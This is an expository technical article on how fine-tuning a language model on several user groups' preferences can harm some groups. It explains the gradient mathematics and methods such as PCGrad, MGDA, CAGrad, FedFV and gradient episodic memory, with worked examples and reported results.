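# Constraining language model fine-tuning so that gains for one group of users do not harm another

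## How can improving a model for one group of users make it worse for another?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on much less data to give the answers people want. Some people want three sentences and others want three pages, and preferences also vary with language, education and values. When developers train one model on the preferences of several groups of users, a change that suits one group can make the model worse for another. Researchers call a measured loss of this kind negative interference.

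Methods for preventing this harm come mostly from two older branches of machine learning. Gradient surgery comes from multi-task learning, which trains one network on several tasks at once. It edits each task's contribution to an update before the contributions are summed. Gradient episodic memory comes from continual learning, in which tasks arrive one after another. It keeps examples from earlier tasks and blocks updates that would raise the loss on them. Both methods use the same simple calculus, which also explains much of the harm.

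### Preferences, losses and adapters

A model's answers depend on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. All users normally share the same parameters, so adjusting them for one group also changes the answers that everyone else gets.

A group here means a set of users whose preference data the developer keeps together and whose results the developer measures separately, such as speakers of one language or people with the same level of education. Much of the research uses tasks, training objectives or simulated users in place of people.

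The data usually take the form of preference pairs: a prompt $x$ with two responses, the preferred one $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. Developers used to fit a separate reward model to such pairs, a network that scores responses, and then train the language model to earn high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate network. Their method, DPO, trains the language model on the pairs directly. For group $j$, with preference pairs $D_j$, the loss is

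$$L_j(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_j}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\,]\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the model before this training, so $s_\theta(y)$ measures how much training has raised or lowered the log-probability of $y$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model near the reference. The quantity inside $\sigma$, called the margin, is positive when training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. At the start the model and the reference are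 identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. A lower group loss means a better fit to that group's preferences.

Training lowers the loss by stepping in the direction opposite to its gradient. The gradient is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to every trainable parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. In DPO, each step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

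Computing a gradient over billions of parameters for each group takes a lot of compute, so many researchers train a LoRA adapter instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learn a correction that is the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses $W_0 + UV$. (They write the product as $BA$, but A and B name groups below.) If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $U$ is $d \times r$ and $V$ is $r \times k$, with a rank $r$ far smaller than either dimension. $U$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained about 84 million adapter parameters on a Llama model with 8 billion, roughly 1 per cent. Developers can also swap adapters, one per task, and could in principle give every group its own. But groups that share a single adapter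 still compete over its parameters, just as they would over the full model's.

### The first-order rule

Suppose training moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta d$, where $d$ is the chosen direction and $\eta$ a small step size. Write $g_j$ for the gradient of group $j$'s loss. A Taylor expansion gives

$$L_j(\theta - \eta d) = L_j(\theta) - \eta\,\langle g_j, d\rangle + \text{terms of order } \eta^2.$$

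For a small enough step, the last terms hardly matter, and the change in group $j$'s loss is about $-\eta\langle g_j, d\rangle$. The inner product $\langle g_j, d\rangle$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The group's loss falls if this sum is positive and rises if it is negative. This first-order rule treats the loss as a straight line over one step.

Now suppose the step follows another group's gradient, $d = g_i$. Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, use the rule in this form and say that two gradients conflict when $\langle g_i, g_j\rangle < 0$, meaning that a small step for group $i$ raises group $j$'s loss. Conflict is mutual because the inner product is symmetric. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*,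 stress this symmetry for pairs of training examples. When the inner product is positive, learning either example also improves performance on the other, which they call transfer, but when it is negative, learning either undoes some of what was learned from the other.

The raw inner product mixes two things, how far the gradients disagree and how long they are. Dividing it by both lengths leaves the cosine similarity,

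$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = \frac{\langle g_i, g_j\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert},$$

which runs from −1 for directly opposed gradients through 0 for perpendicular ones to +1 for aligned ones.

A model with only two parameters can show how this happens. Let group A's gradient be $g_A = (1, 0)$ and group B's be $g_B = (-3, 1)$. Their inner product is −3 and their cosine is about −0.95, so the gradients conflict. Ordinary joint training steps along the average of the two, $(-1, 0.5)$.

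| Step direction | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| A's gradient alone, (1, 0) | −η | +3η |
| B's gradient alone, (−3, 1) | +3η | −10η |
| Average, (−1, 0.5) | +η | −3.5η |

The averaged step raises A's loss by $\eta$ and lowers B's by $3.5\eta$, so the average loss falls by $1.25\eta$. A developer who watches only that average sees the model improving while it gets worse for group A.

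Conflict alone does not produce this outcome. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, the paper that introduced gradient surgery, note that conflicting gradients are not harmful by themselves, since averaging them is the right way to lower the average loss. Whether a particular group loses depends on size too. If training weights the groups by $w_A$ and $w_B$, the first-order rule says that A's loss rises exactly when

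$$\cos(g_A, g_B) < -\frac{w_A\lVert g_A\rVert}{w_B\lVert g_B\rVert}.$$

In the example the weights are equal and B's gradient is about 3.2 times as long as A's, which puts the threshold at −0.32. The actual cosine of −0.95 is well below it. Had the two gradients been equally long, the threshold would have been −1, which no cosine can fall below, and a small averaged step could not have harmed either group. (With three or more groups this protection goes, because several can jointly outweigh one.)

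### Opposed tastes and unequal influence

The inequality has disagreement on one side and influence on the other, and both are real causes of harm.

Improving a model for one group can make it worse for another when the groups disagree about which responses are better. If group A prefers the short answer to a prompt and group B the long one, training on A's preferences makes the short answer more probable, while training on B's makes it less probable. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated this with 60 artificial raters, of whom 20 favoured concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 a technical or formal style. A single reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons agreed with the best-served group 56.2 per cent of the time and with the others 41.2 and 40.3 per cent. Random guessing would agree 50 per cent of the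 time, so the model ranked responses wrongly more often than not for two of the three groups. The paper calls the best-served group a majority, but all three groups were the same size, so conflicting preferences are the likelier explanation. The experiment used only 971 comparisons and a simple logistic regression as the reward model, and no language model was fine-tuned, so it illustrates the mechanism but is a poor guide to the size of the effect in practice.

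Real votes also differ between groups. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, split human votes from LMArena, a public site where people compare the answers of two models, by the language of the prompt. A rule that looked for the strongest choice on the pooled votes selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that model did markedly less well with some language groups and was not the best for all of them. A rule that protected the worst-served group spread its choice over four models. Part of the difference between groups may be due to competence, since a model can write one language less well than another.

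A group's influence on training depends partly on how much data it supplies. Pooled training weights groups by their number of preference pairs, so a group with nine times as many pairs has nine times the weight. By the inequality above, if the two groups' gradients are equally long, even mild disagreement harms the smaller group, since any cosine below about −0.11 is enough. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) add in *PAFO* that common preferences also produce more consistent gradients, which reinforce each other from step to step. On one of their benchmarks, DSP, a reward model trained in the ordinary way predicted majority users' preferences with 78.8 per cent accuracy and minority users' preferences with 31.5 per cent. The minority figure is far below chance, which suggests that opposed tastes and unequal data both contributed. Their method, which draws on each user's history and on models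 specialised by group, raised minority accuracy to 74.5 per cent and left majority accuracy almost unchanged at 78.7 per cent.

The evidence from human annotators is more limited. *MixDPO* (2026) reports results for a small Llama model after DPO on two preference datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, with annotators grouped by education. In both datasets, the education groups with the fewest comparisons tended to have below-average margins, which the overall average hid. This gap shows that the model fits these groups less well, but not that training made it worse for them.

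Groups with equal amounts of data can still influence training unequally, because their gradients can differ in length for other reasons. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on several tasks at once, sampling every task equally often. Their groups were tasks, such as arithmetic and harder mathematics. The arithmetic gradient was up to 5.7 times as long as the others (33 times in squared length). At that ratio, training on arithmetic and another task together would make the other task worse if the cosine between their gradients were below about −0.17.

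The tasks whose long gradients dominate training are not always the ones that improve most. Wu and colleagues found that in the second half of training, arithmetic had the longest gradients and the smallest gains. Sampling tasks in proportion to gradient size did not reliably help. On the three mathematics tasks, it lowered the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 69.7 to 66.0 per cent, though it slightly improved a 3-billion-parameter model. The study covered only reinforcement learning, so whether preference training shows imbalances as large as these is an open question.

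### Groups that arrive later

So far, every group has had data throughout training. In this joint setting, which Yu and colleagues study, the developer can compute and compare all the gradients at each step. But data often arrive in stages. For example, a company might launch a model for one market, collect preferences in a second market a year later, and fine-tune the existing model on only the new data. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) study this sequential setting in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. They use the term backward transfer for the effect of learning a new task on performance on an earlier one. Large negative backward transfer is called catastrophic forgetting.

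The change of setting reduces the weight $w_A$ of the group served first to zero, which raises the threshold in the inequality to zero. Any conflict, however small, now raises that group's loss.

Drift can harm the group even without conflict. Suppose the first stage of training leaves group A near the minimum of its loss, where its gradient is almost zero. The first-order rule then predicts almost no change in A's loss, whichever way the parameters move. But the rule omits terms of order $\eta^2$, which are positive near the minimum and add up over hundreds of steps. A's gradient grows again as the model moves away from the minimum, but training uses it to correct the drift only while A's data remain in the mix.

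Bhandari and colleagues found a pattern that fits this account, though they studied training objectives rather than groups of users. In one experiment, they ran DPO on the HH-RLHF dataset, first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness. They measured the share of held-out pairs on which the model favoured the preferred answer more than the original model did, where 50 per cent is neutral. The share for helpfulness fell from 66.1 to 55.4 per cent during the harmlessness stage. Yet they found no pairs with opposite labels under the two objectives, and the two gradients were nearly perpendicular whenever they measured them. They suggest that drift, a difference in signal strength or the loss of exposure to earlier data is a likelier cause than direct opposition. They call this evidence only suggestive, because they measured gradients only in the adapter and against one fixed batch of examples.

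The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because a method that corrects gradients only when their inner product is negative will change nothing when they are perpendicular.

### Harm compared with what?

Whether a group has been harmed depends on the model one compares with, and the literature uses at least three baselines.

Gradient methods mostly measure harm relative to the model one step earlier. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato first required that the loss on earlier tasks not exceed its value at the end of the previous task. They then replaced this requirement with the condition that no single update may raise that loss, so developers don't need to store old models. To first order, the condition is $\langle g_j, d\rangle \ge 0$ for every protected group. It takes little compute to check, but it forbids temporary increases in a group's loss even when later steps would more than reverse them.

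Users are more likely to care about how a model compares with the one they had before fine-tuning. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) uses this baseline for factual knowledge. It counts answers that went from right to wrong separately from those that went from wrong to right, because many changes in both directions can leave the total unchanged. When training happens in stages, the comparison needs to specify which earlier model it uses. In the experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness, helpfulness ended at 55.4 per cent, nearly 11 points below its level at the end of the helpfulness stage but about 5 points above the original model's.

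The third comparison is with a model trained for that group alone. *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models* (Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov, 2020) measures interference between languages this way, by comparing bilingual models with monolingual ones. This is often the most demanding baseline. In the simulation with 60 raters, even the best-served group did 7.3 points better when each taste had its own reward model, so by this standard pooling had left every group worse off. But a group with little data may get a poor model of its own, which makes the baseline easier to beat. Wang and colleagues found that Swahili, which had the least text of the languages they studied, generally did better when it shared a model with English.

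Zhao and colleagues define a new model as a Pareto improvement on a baseline if no group's utility falls and at least one group's rises, where utility can be the negative of the group's loss. The definition works with any baseline. A developer usually promises a small group less by using the model before fine-tuning as the baseline than by using the best model that could have been trained for that group.

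## How does gradient surgery change an update when groups conflict?

Gradient surgery removes the part of each group's gradient that works against another group. Yu and colleagues call their version PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", and several later methods build on it.

### PCGrad step by step

At each training step, PCGrad does the following.

1. Compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for every group from a batch of that group's data, and make a working copy $g_i'$.
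2. For group $i$, go through the other groups in random order. For each group $j$, take the inner product of the working copy $g_i'$ with $j$'s original gradient $g_j$.
3. If the inner product is negative, subtract from $g_i'$ its component along $g_j$:

$$g_i' \leftarrow g_i' - \frac{\langle g_i', g_j\rangle}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\, g_j .$$

If it is zero or positive, $g_i'$ stays the same.
4. After every group has been processed, the sum of the working copies goes to the usual optimiser in place of the ordinary gradient.

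The subtraction in the third step is a projection that makes $g_i'$ perpendicular to $g_j$, so to first order a small step along $g_i'$ neither helps nor harms group $j$. When two groups' gradients already agree, the method leaves them unchanged, and the groups can still help each other.

Some implementations average the working copies instead of adding them. Hoang and colleagues do this to keep the update's size comparable with that of other methods. The update's direction is the same either way. The numbers below use the average to allow direct comparison with ordinary joint training.

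Take the two groups from before, with $g_A = (1, 0)$ and $g_B = (-3, 1)$. Their inner product is −3, so PCGrad adjusts both:

$$g_A' = (1,0) + \tfrac{3}{10}(-3,1) = (0.1,\ 0.3), \qquad g_B' = (-3,1) + 3\,(1,0) = (0,\ 1).$$

The average of the two is $(0.05, 0.65)$. By the first-order rule, a step along it lowers A's loss by $0.05\eta$ and B's by $0.5\eta$, whereas the ordinary averaged step raised A's loss by $\eta$.

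With two groups this always works, to first order. B's projected gradient is perpendicular to $g_A$ and has no effect on A, so only A's own projected gradient matters. The change in A's loss is

$$-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\,\langle g_A, g_A'\rangle = -\tfrac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert g_A\rVert^2\bigl(1-\cos^2(g_A,g_B)\bigr),$$

which is never positive. The same holds for B. With three or more groups the argument breaks down, because a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed.

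Protecting A reduces B's gain from $3.5\eta$ to $0.5\eta$, and the average loss falls by $0.275\eta$ instead of $1.25\eta$. Some of this reduction comes from a shorter step, since the PCGrad vector has length 0.65 and the ordinary average has length 1.12. A developer could make up the difference in length with a higher learning rate, and B would then gain $0.86\eta$. But no vector of length 1.12 that spares A can give B more than $1.12\eta$. Most of B's lost gain therefore results from sparing A, whichever method is used.

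Writing out both projections shows what PCGrad has done to the two groups' influence:

$$g_A' + g_B' = \Bigl(1 - \frac{\langle g_A,g_B\rangle}{\lVert g_A\rVert^2}\Bigr) g_A + \Bigl(1 - \frac{\langle g_A,g_B\rangle}{\lVert g_B\rVert^2}\Bigr) g_B = 4\,g_A + 1.3\,g_B .$$

This identity appears in the appendix to Yu and colleagues' paper. When two groups conflict, PCGrad is a weighted sum whose weights change at every step, with the larger weight going to the group with the shorter gradient. If the two gradients are equally long, the weights are equal, so PCGrad lengthens the step but leaves its direction unchanged. The direction needs no correction in this case because a small step along the average gradient harms neither group.

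### When conflict does damage

Yu and colleagues argue that conflict seriously disrupts training when two other conditions are also present, a combination they call the "tragic triad". One is a large difference in gradient length, which makes one task dominate the average. The other is high curvature, meaning that the gradient changes quickly along the step, so the straight-line prediction is poor.

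Upward curvature makes the averaged step worse for both groups. Suppose both losses in the example have a second derivative of 20 along that step, and $\eta$ is 0.1. The first-order rule predicts that B's loss falls by 0.35 and A's rises by 0.10. Curvature adds 0.125 to each, so B's loss falls by only 0.225 and A's rises by 0.225. The average loss therefore stays the same, although the first-order rule predicted that it would fall. Yu and colleagues built a two-dimensional problem with two deep, curved valleys in which Adam, a standard optimiser, stalls in this way. Adding PCGrad lets Adam keep making progress.

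They also prove two main theorems about PCGrad, both for two tasks. The first assumes that both losses are convex (bowl-shaped) and that the step size is at most $1/M$, where $M$ is the largest rate at which the gradient of the total loss can change. Training then converges either to the minimum of the total loss or to a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed. At such a point both projections are zero, so training stops, possibly well short of the minimum. The point is Pareto stationary, meaning that no small step lowers both losses at once. Yu and colleagues expect this to be rare in practice, because gradients computed on random batches are noisy and seldom exactly opposed.

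The second theorem gives conditions under which one PCGrad step leaves the total loss no higher than one ordinary step would. They match the triad. The cosine must be at or below $-\Phi$, where

$$\Phi = \frac{2\lVert g_A\rVert\,\lVert g_B\rVert}{\lVert g_A\rVert^2+\lVert g_B\rVert^2}$$

is 1 for gradients of equal length and shrinks towards 0 as they become more unequal. In the example $\Phi$ is 0.57 and the cosine is −0.95, so this condition holds. The curvature must also be high enough, and the step large enough.

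The last requirement weakens the result considerably. The step must be at least $2/M$ (at least about $3/M$ in the example), but the first theorem allows at most $1/M$, so no step size satisfies both. An inequality in the proof of the second theorem also implies that an ordinary step this large does not reduce the total loss. The theorem therefore shows only that PCGrad does no worse than ordinary training when the learning rate is too high for ordinary training to work. Because the theorem concerns the total loss, the first-order calculation above is a more useful guarantee for a developer worried about group A.

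### Results from vision and robotics

In the original 2020 experiments, the groups were tasks for image networks and simulated robots. The largest gains came in Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks such as pressing a button. Yu and colleagues report that a single controller trained with PCGrad learned all the tasks in the ten-task version and about 70 per cent in the fifty-task version. Without PCGrad, a single controller learned fewer than half in each. Separate controllers for each task eventually did as well, but needed about 2 million more samples on the ten tasks and 15 million more on the fifty.

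A later comparison by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, found a smaller benefit. Adding PCGrad raised the shared controller's success rate from 49 to 72 per cent on the ten tasks and from 36 to 50 per cent on the fifty. Separate controllers still did better, at 90 and 74 per cent.

The improvements on images were more modest. Yu and colleagues divided CIFAR-100, a standard collection of labelled pictures, into 20 tasks. A single network trained with PCGrad classified 71 per cent of pictures correctly, compared with 67.7 per cent for separate networks. Adding PCGrad to a stronger design, which routes tasks differently through the network, raised accuracy from 74.7 to 77.5 per cent.

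In the robot tasks, Yu and colleagues tried applying only PCGrad's change to the update's direction or only its change to the update's length. Both did worse than the full method, and changing only the length did much worse. In a test on indoor scenes, PCGrad did not make the training losses fall faster, but two of the three tasks ended with lower loss on new images. Yu and colleagues suggest that PCGrad acted there as a regulariser, making the network generalise better, and that supervised learning and reinforcement learning may face different problems. Preference training with DPO looks more like the supervised case, so the large robot gains may be a poor guide to how PCGrad would perform there.

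### MGDA and CAGrad

PCGrad works through the groups in pairs. Two related methods use all the gradients together, solving a small optimisation problem at each step to find the update.

The older method is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* (Désidéri, 2012) introduced it to find a direction that improves every objective, and *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) adapted it to deep networks. MGDA considers every weighted average of the group gradients, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. These averages form the convex hull of the gradients, which for two groups is the line segment between them. MGDA uses the shortest vector in the hull as the gradient for its update.

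For two groups there is a formula for A's weight:

$$\alpha = \frac{\langle g_B - g_A,\ g_B\rangle}{\lVert g_A - g_B\rVert^2} = \frac{13}{17},$$

cut off at 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range. The update is $\tfrac{13}{17}g_A + \tfrac{4}{17}g_B = (\tfrac{1}{17}, \tfrac{4}{17})$. It lowers both groups' losses by $\eta/17$, or about $0.06\eta$.

If $d$ is the shortest vector in the hull, then $\langle g_j, d\rangle \ge \lVert d\rVert^2$ for every group $j$, because otherwise moving slightly from $d$ towards $g_j$ would give a shorter vector. Every group therefore improves to first order, however many groups there are, and those with a positive weight improve equally. If the shortest vector is zero, no direction improves every group, so the model is at a Pareto stationary point and MGDA stops. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) gives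 an equivalent form of the rule, in which MGDA picks the direction that maximizes the smallest predicted improvement across groups, minus a penalty for long steps.

This gives MGDA a stronger guarantee than PCGrad, but it lets a group near the minimum of its loss slow progress for the rest. If A were in that position, with a gradient a tenth as long, both groups would gain about sixty times less from a step of the same $\eta$. Once A's gradient reaches zero, training stops, even if B's loss could still fall a lot. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues got a poor result with MGDA. They trained an image classifier on 2,000 labelled pictures, with two auxiliary tasks on unlabelled ones. Accuracy fell from 81.4 to 60.8 per cent when they added MGDA, which they say neglected the main task.

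Their own method, conflict-averse gradient descent or CAGrad, starts from the ordinary average $g_0$ and allows only limited departures from it. Within that limit it picks the update with the best result for the worst-off group:

$$\max_d\ \min_j\ \langle g_j, d\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert d - g_0\rVert \le c\,\lVert g_0\rVert .$$

The developer sets $c$. At $c = 0$ the method is ordinary training, and as $c$ grows its direction approaches that of MGDA. Although $d$ has as many entries as the model has parameters, the solver only has to find one weight per group. Liu and colleagues prove that for any $c$ below 1, with a small enough step size, CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average loss. They present this as an advantage over PCGrad and MGDA, which can stop at any Pareto stationary point, depending on where training began.

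That guarantee applies only to the average, so a step can still harm a group. In the example with $c = 0.5$, CAGrad's update is $(-0.44, 0.5)$, and A's loss still rises, by $0.44\eta$ instead of $\eta$. It stops rising only when $c$ reaches about 0.89. In their two experiments on scene understanding, Liu and colleagues settled on 0.4 and 0.2, but they chose $c$ by the average training loss, and someone who wants to protect a group would have to choose it differently.

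| Update | Direction | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | (−1, 0.5) | +η | −3.5η |
| PCGrad (averaged) | (0.05, 0.65) | −0.05η | −0.5η |
| MGDA | (0.06, 0.24) | −0.06η | −0.06η |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (−0.44, 0.5) | +0.44η | −1.82η |

The ranking of the methods depended on the dataset. Liu and colleagues measured how far each method fell short of separate networks, averaged over the tasks. On the indoor scenes, the shortfall was 5.6 per cent for ordinary training, 4.0 for PCGrad, 1.4 for MGDA and 0.2 for CAGrad. On street scenes, it was 22.6 per cent for ordinary training, 18.3 for PCGrad, 44.1 for MGDA and 11.6 for CAGrad. CAGrad did best on both, but MGDA went from second best to worst.

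All three methods need a separate gradient for each group, and Sener and Koltun note that this roughly multiplies training time by the number of tasks. For some network designs, they avoid the extra time with an approximation that needs only one backward pass. Liu and colleagues instead compute individual gradients for a random subset of tasks at each step. This made CAGrad about five times as fast as PCGrad on the fifty robot tasks but lowered its success rate by 2 points. Memory is also a problem for large language models, so Hoang and colleagues apply these methods to one block of parameters at a time.

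### Protecting a chosen group

PCGrad adjusts both gradients in a conflicting pair. A developer who wants to protect one group can instead project only the other group's gradient.

In the example, protecting A keeps $g_A = (1, 0)$ and changes B's gradient to $(0, 1)$. The average of the two gradients is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which lowers A's loss by $0.5\eta$ but raises B's by $\eta$ and the average loss by $0.25\eta$. Protecting B instead gives an average gradient of $(-1.45, 0.65)$, which lowers B's loss by $5\eta$ but raises A's by $1.45\eta$, more than ordinary training did.

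With one-sided projection, the choice of which group to protect therefore determines which group can be harmed. The projection stops B's gradient from hurting A, but A's full gradient still goes into the update and can hurt B. Both groups can still improve when the conflict is mild or the unprotected group has a much longer gradient, but here the gradients are too strongly opposed.

*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to robot training, where the ranking is easy to defend. The groups are terms in the robot's reward. Some terms measure whether the robot does its job, such as reaching a target speed, and others encourage smooth or efficient movement. When the two types conflict, the method projects only the gradient of the smoothness or efficiency term. It handles conflicts within each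 type as PCGrad does. Across 13 simulated tasks, the method beat standard training by 4.6 per cent on average, and it tended to help more on tasks with more conflict (a rank correlation of 0.74).

Ranking one group of users above another is harder to justify than ranking a robot's balance above its energy use, and the mathematics does not determine which group should come first. One possible rule is to protect whichever group the model currently serves worst.

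### FedFV: surgery across people's devices

FedFV (federated fair averaging) follows this rule. In *Federated Learning with Fair Averaging* (2021), Wang, Fan and colleagues designed it for federated learning, where a shared model learns from data that stay on people's phones or other devices. In each round, a central server sends the model to a random sample of devices, called clients. Each client trains the model briefly on its own data and returns the resulting change, which the server treats as that client's gradient. The standard method, FedAvg, averages these gradients.

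Each client is thus its own group, and averaging can produce a model that works poorly for some of them. Wang and colleagues give the example of a face recognition model that works well for younger people, who use their devices more and so supply more data, but less well for older people. They attribute such differences to conflicting gradients of very different lengths, the same problem Yu and colleagues had identified between tasks. FedFV changes PCGrad in three main ways.

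Wang and colleagues replace the random order of projections with one based on loss. Each client reports its training loss along with its gradient, and the server projects gradients off those of the lowest-loss clients first and the highest-loss clients last. The order matters because each projection can partly undo the ones before it. Under some assumptions, they prove that the later a client's gradient serves as the target, the smaller the bound on its remaining conflict with the final update, so the clients with the highest losses get the tightest bound.

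It can also leave the gradients of a share $\alpha$ of the clients, those with the highest losses, unchanged. The server still projects the other clients' gradients off these, so the projection is one-sided and favours the worst-served clients. With $\alpha = 0$ any client's gradient can be adjusted, and with $\alpha = 1$ none can, so the method reduces to FedAvg.

Finally, FedFV deals with clients that are absent from a round because the server did not pick them or their connection failed. The server stores the latest gradient from every client. For each of the last $\tau$ rounds, starting with the oldest, it adds up the stored gradients from that round that conflict with the planned update. If the update conflicts with this sum, the server projects the update to remove the conflicting component. It then rescales the result to the length of the plain average, since projection can lengthen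 gradients. A stored gradient only estimates the absent client's current gradient, because the client computed it on an earlier version of the model. This is presumably why the server handles the most recent gradients last, when they have the most effect on the update.

Wang and colleagues simulated clients by dividing up standard image collections, so the experiments involved no real users. In the larger test they split CIFAR-10, which has ten types of picture, among 100 clients so that each held only a few types, and sampled 10 clients per round. Under FedAvg the average accuracy was 46.9 per cent, but the worst-served 5 per cent of clients got only 19.8 per cent. FedFV raised their accuracy to 28.3 per cent without stored gradients, and to 32.2 per cent with gradients stored from the previous ten rounds. The average rose to 50.4 per cent, and the best-served 5 per cent stayed at about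 69 to 70 per cent. A rival method that gives more weight to clients with high losses raised the worst-served to 26.6 per cent at its strongest setting, but lowered the best-served by almost 6 points.

In this test, the worst-served clients gained a lot and the best-served lost nothing. The result was less favorable in a smaller test with three clients, each holding pictures of one type of clothing. All three took part in every round, so stored gradients did not affect the result.

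| Method | Shirts | Pullovers | T-shirts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 64.3 | 87.0 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| FedFV, α = 0 | 61.1 | 89.3 | 91.1 | 80.5 |
| FedFV, α = 1/3 | 77.1 | 80.7 | 81.1 | 79.6 |
| FedFV, α = 2/3 | 77.9 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 80.3 |

When FedFV could adjust every client's gradient, the shirt client, already the worst off, ended up 3 percentage points less accurate than under plain averaging. It gained only when it could keep its own gradient, which lowered the other two clients' accuracy by 5.6 and 8.5 points at $\alpha = 2/3$. Average accuracy hardly changed in any of the four rows.

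The order of projection also made a large difference. With $\alpha = 0$, the standard deviation of accuracy across the three clients was 13.8 points in FedFV's order, 20.1 in random order and 22.1 in reverse. (The paper labels this figure a variance, but the numbers match a standard deviation.) Plain averaging gave 11.5. The random-order version is PCGrad apart from the rescaling, so here ordinary gradient surgery left the clients' accuracies further apart than plain averaging did. One likely reason is that a client whose gradient opposes both of the others has its gradient cut back twice, while the others have theirs cut back once.

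*Multi-dimensional Fair Federated Learning* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2023) later tested the loss-based order on small classifiers with four hidden layers, using records about people, including census and bank data, divided among five clients. Its method, mFairFL, also penalises the model for treating men and women, or different age groups, differently. It corrects a pair of gradients whenever their cosine falls below a running average of its past values, so unlike PCGrad it can act on gradients that do not strictly conflict. On all three datasets, unfairness between clients was lowest with the loss-based order, higher with a random order and highest with the reverse order. On the census data, the scores were 0.036, 0.049 and 0.064 respectively.

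## How can groups that were served first be protected during later training?

Gradient surgery needs a gradient from every group at every step, but when groups are added in stages, later training no longer produces gradients for the earlier ones. Continual learning methods address this by keeping something from the earlier stage, such as a few examples, some gradient directions or a summary of the network's internal activity.

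### Gradient episodic memory

In gradient episodic memory (GEM), Lopez-Paz and Ranzato divide a fixed number of memory slots equally among the tasks and fill each task's share with the last examples the model saw from it. A developer using GEM for preference training would keep some preference pairs from each group.

The simplest way to use the memory would be to train on it along with the new data, but Lopez-Paz and Ranzato argue that the model would then overfit to the few stored examples. Another option is to hold the model's predictions on earlier tasks fixed, but then performance on those tasks could never improve. GEM instead uses the stored examples to check each update while training on a new group.

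1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the new group's loss.
2. For every earlier group $k$, compute the gradient $g_k$ of the loss on that group's stored examples, using the current parameters.
3. If $\langle g_k, g\rangle \ge 0$ for every earlier group, use $g$ as the update.
4. Otherwise, use the nearest vector to $g$ that conflicts with no earlier group:

$$\min_d\ \tfrac12\lVert d - g\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle g_k, d\rangle \ge 0 \ \text{ for every earlier group } k.$$

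The last step is a quadratic program, meaning that it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. It has as many unknowns as the model has parameters, but an equivalent problem, called the dual, has only one unknown per earlier group. If $G$ is the matrix whose rows are the gradients $g_k$, the dual is

$$\min_{v \ge 0}\ \tfrac12\, v^\top G G^\top v + (Gg)^\top v, \qquad\text{and then}\qquad d = g + G^\top v .$$

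Each $v_k$ is the amount of group $k$'s gradient that GEM adds to the update. It is zero for any group whose constraint holds without that addition. (The original paper puts a minus sign in front of the stored gradients, which, taken literally, would leave a conflicting gradient uncorrected.) In the largest of the original experiments, the network had about 1.1 million parameters, but the dual never had more than 19 unknowns. Most of the computing time goes into step 2, which needs a backward pass for every earlier group.

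Take the two groups from before, with $g_A = (1, 0)$ and $g_B = (-3, 1)$, and suppose that A came first and training now uses only B's data. The inner product is −3, so GEM sets $v = 3$ and the update becomes

$$d = (-3, 1) + 3\,(1, 0) = (0, 1).$$

A's loss now stays level instead of rising by $3\eta$, and B's falls by $\eta$ instead of $10\eta$. This is the one-sided projection described earlier, except that A's own gradient is no longer part of the update, so A does not improve. With one protected group, B keeps a share $1-\cos^2(g_A, g_B)$ of its gain whenever the gradients conflict. That share is a tenth here, but it would be three quarters at a cosine of −0.5 and 99 per cent at −0.1.

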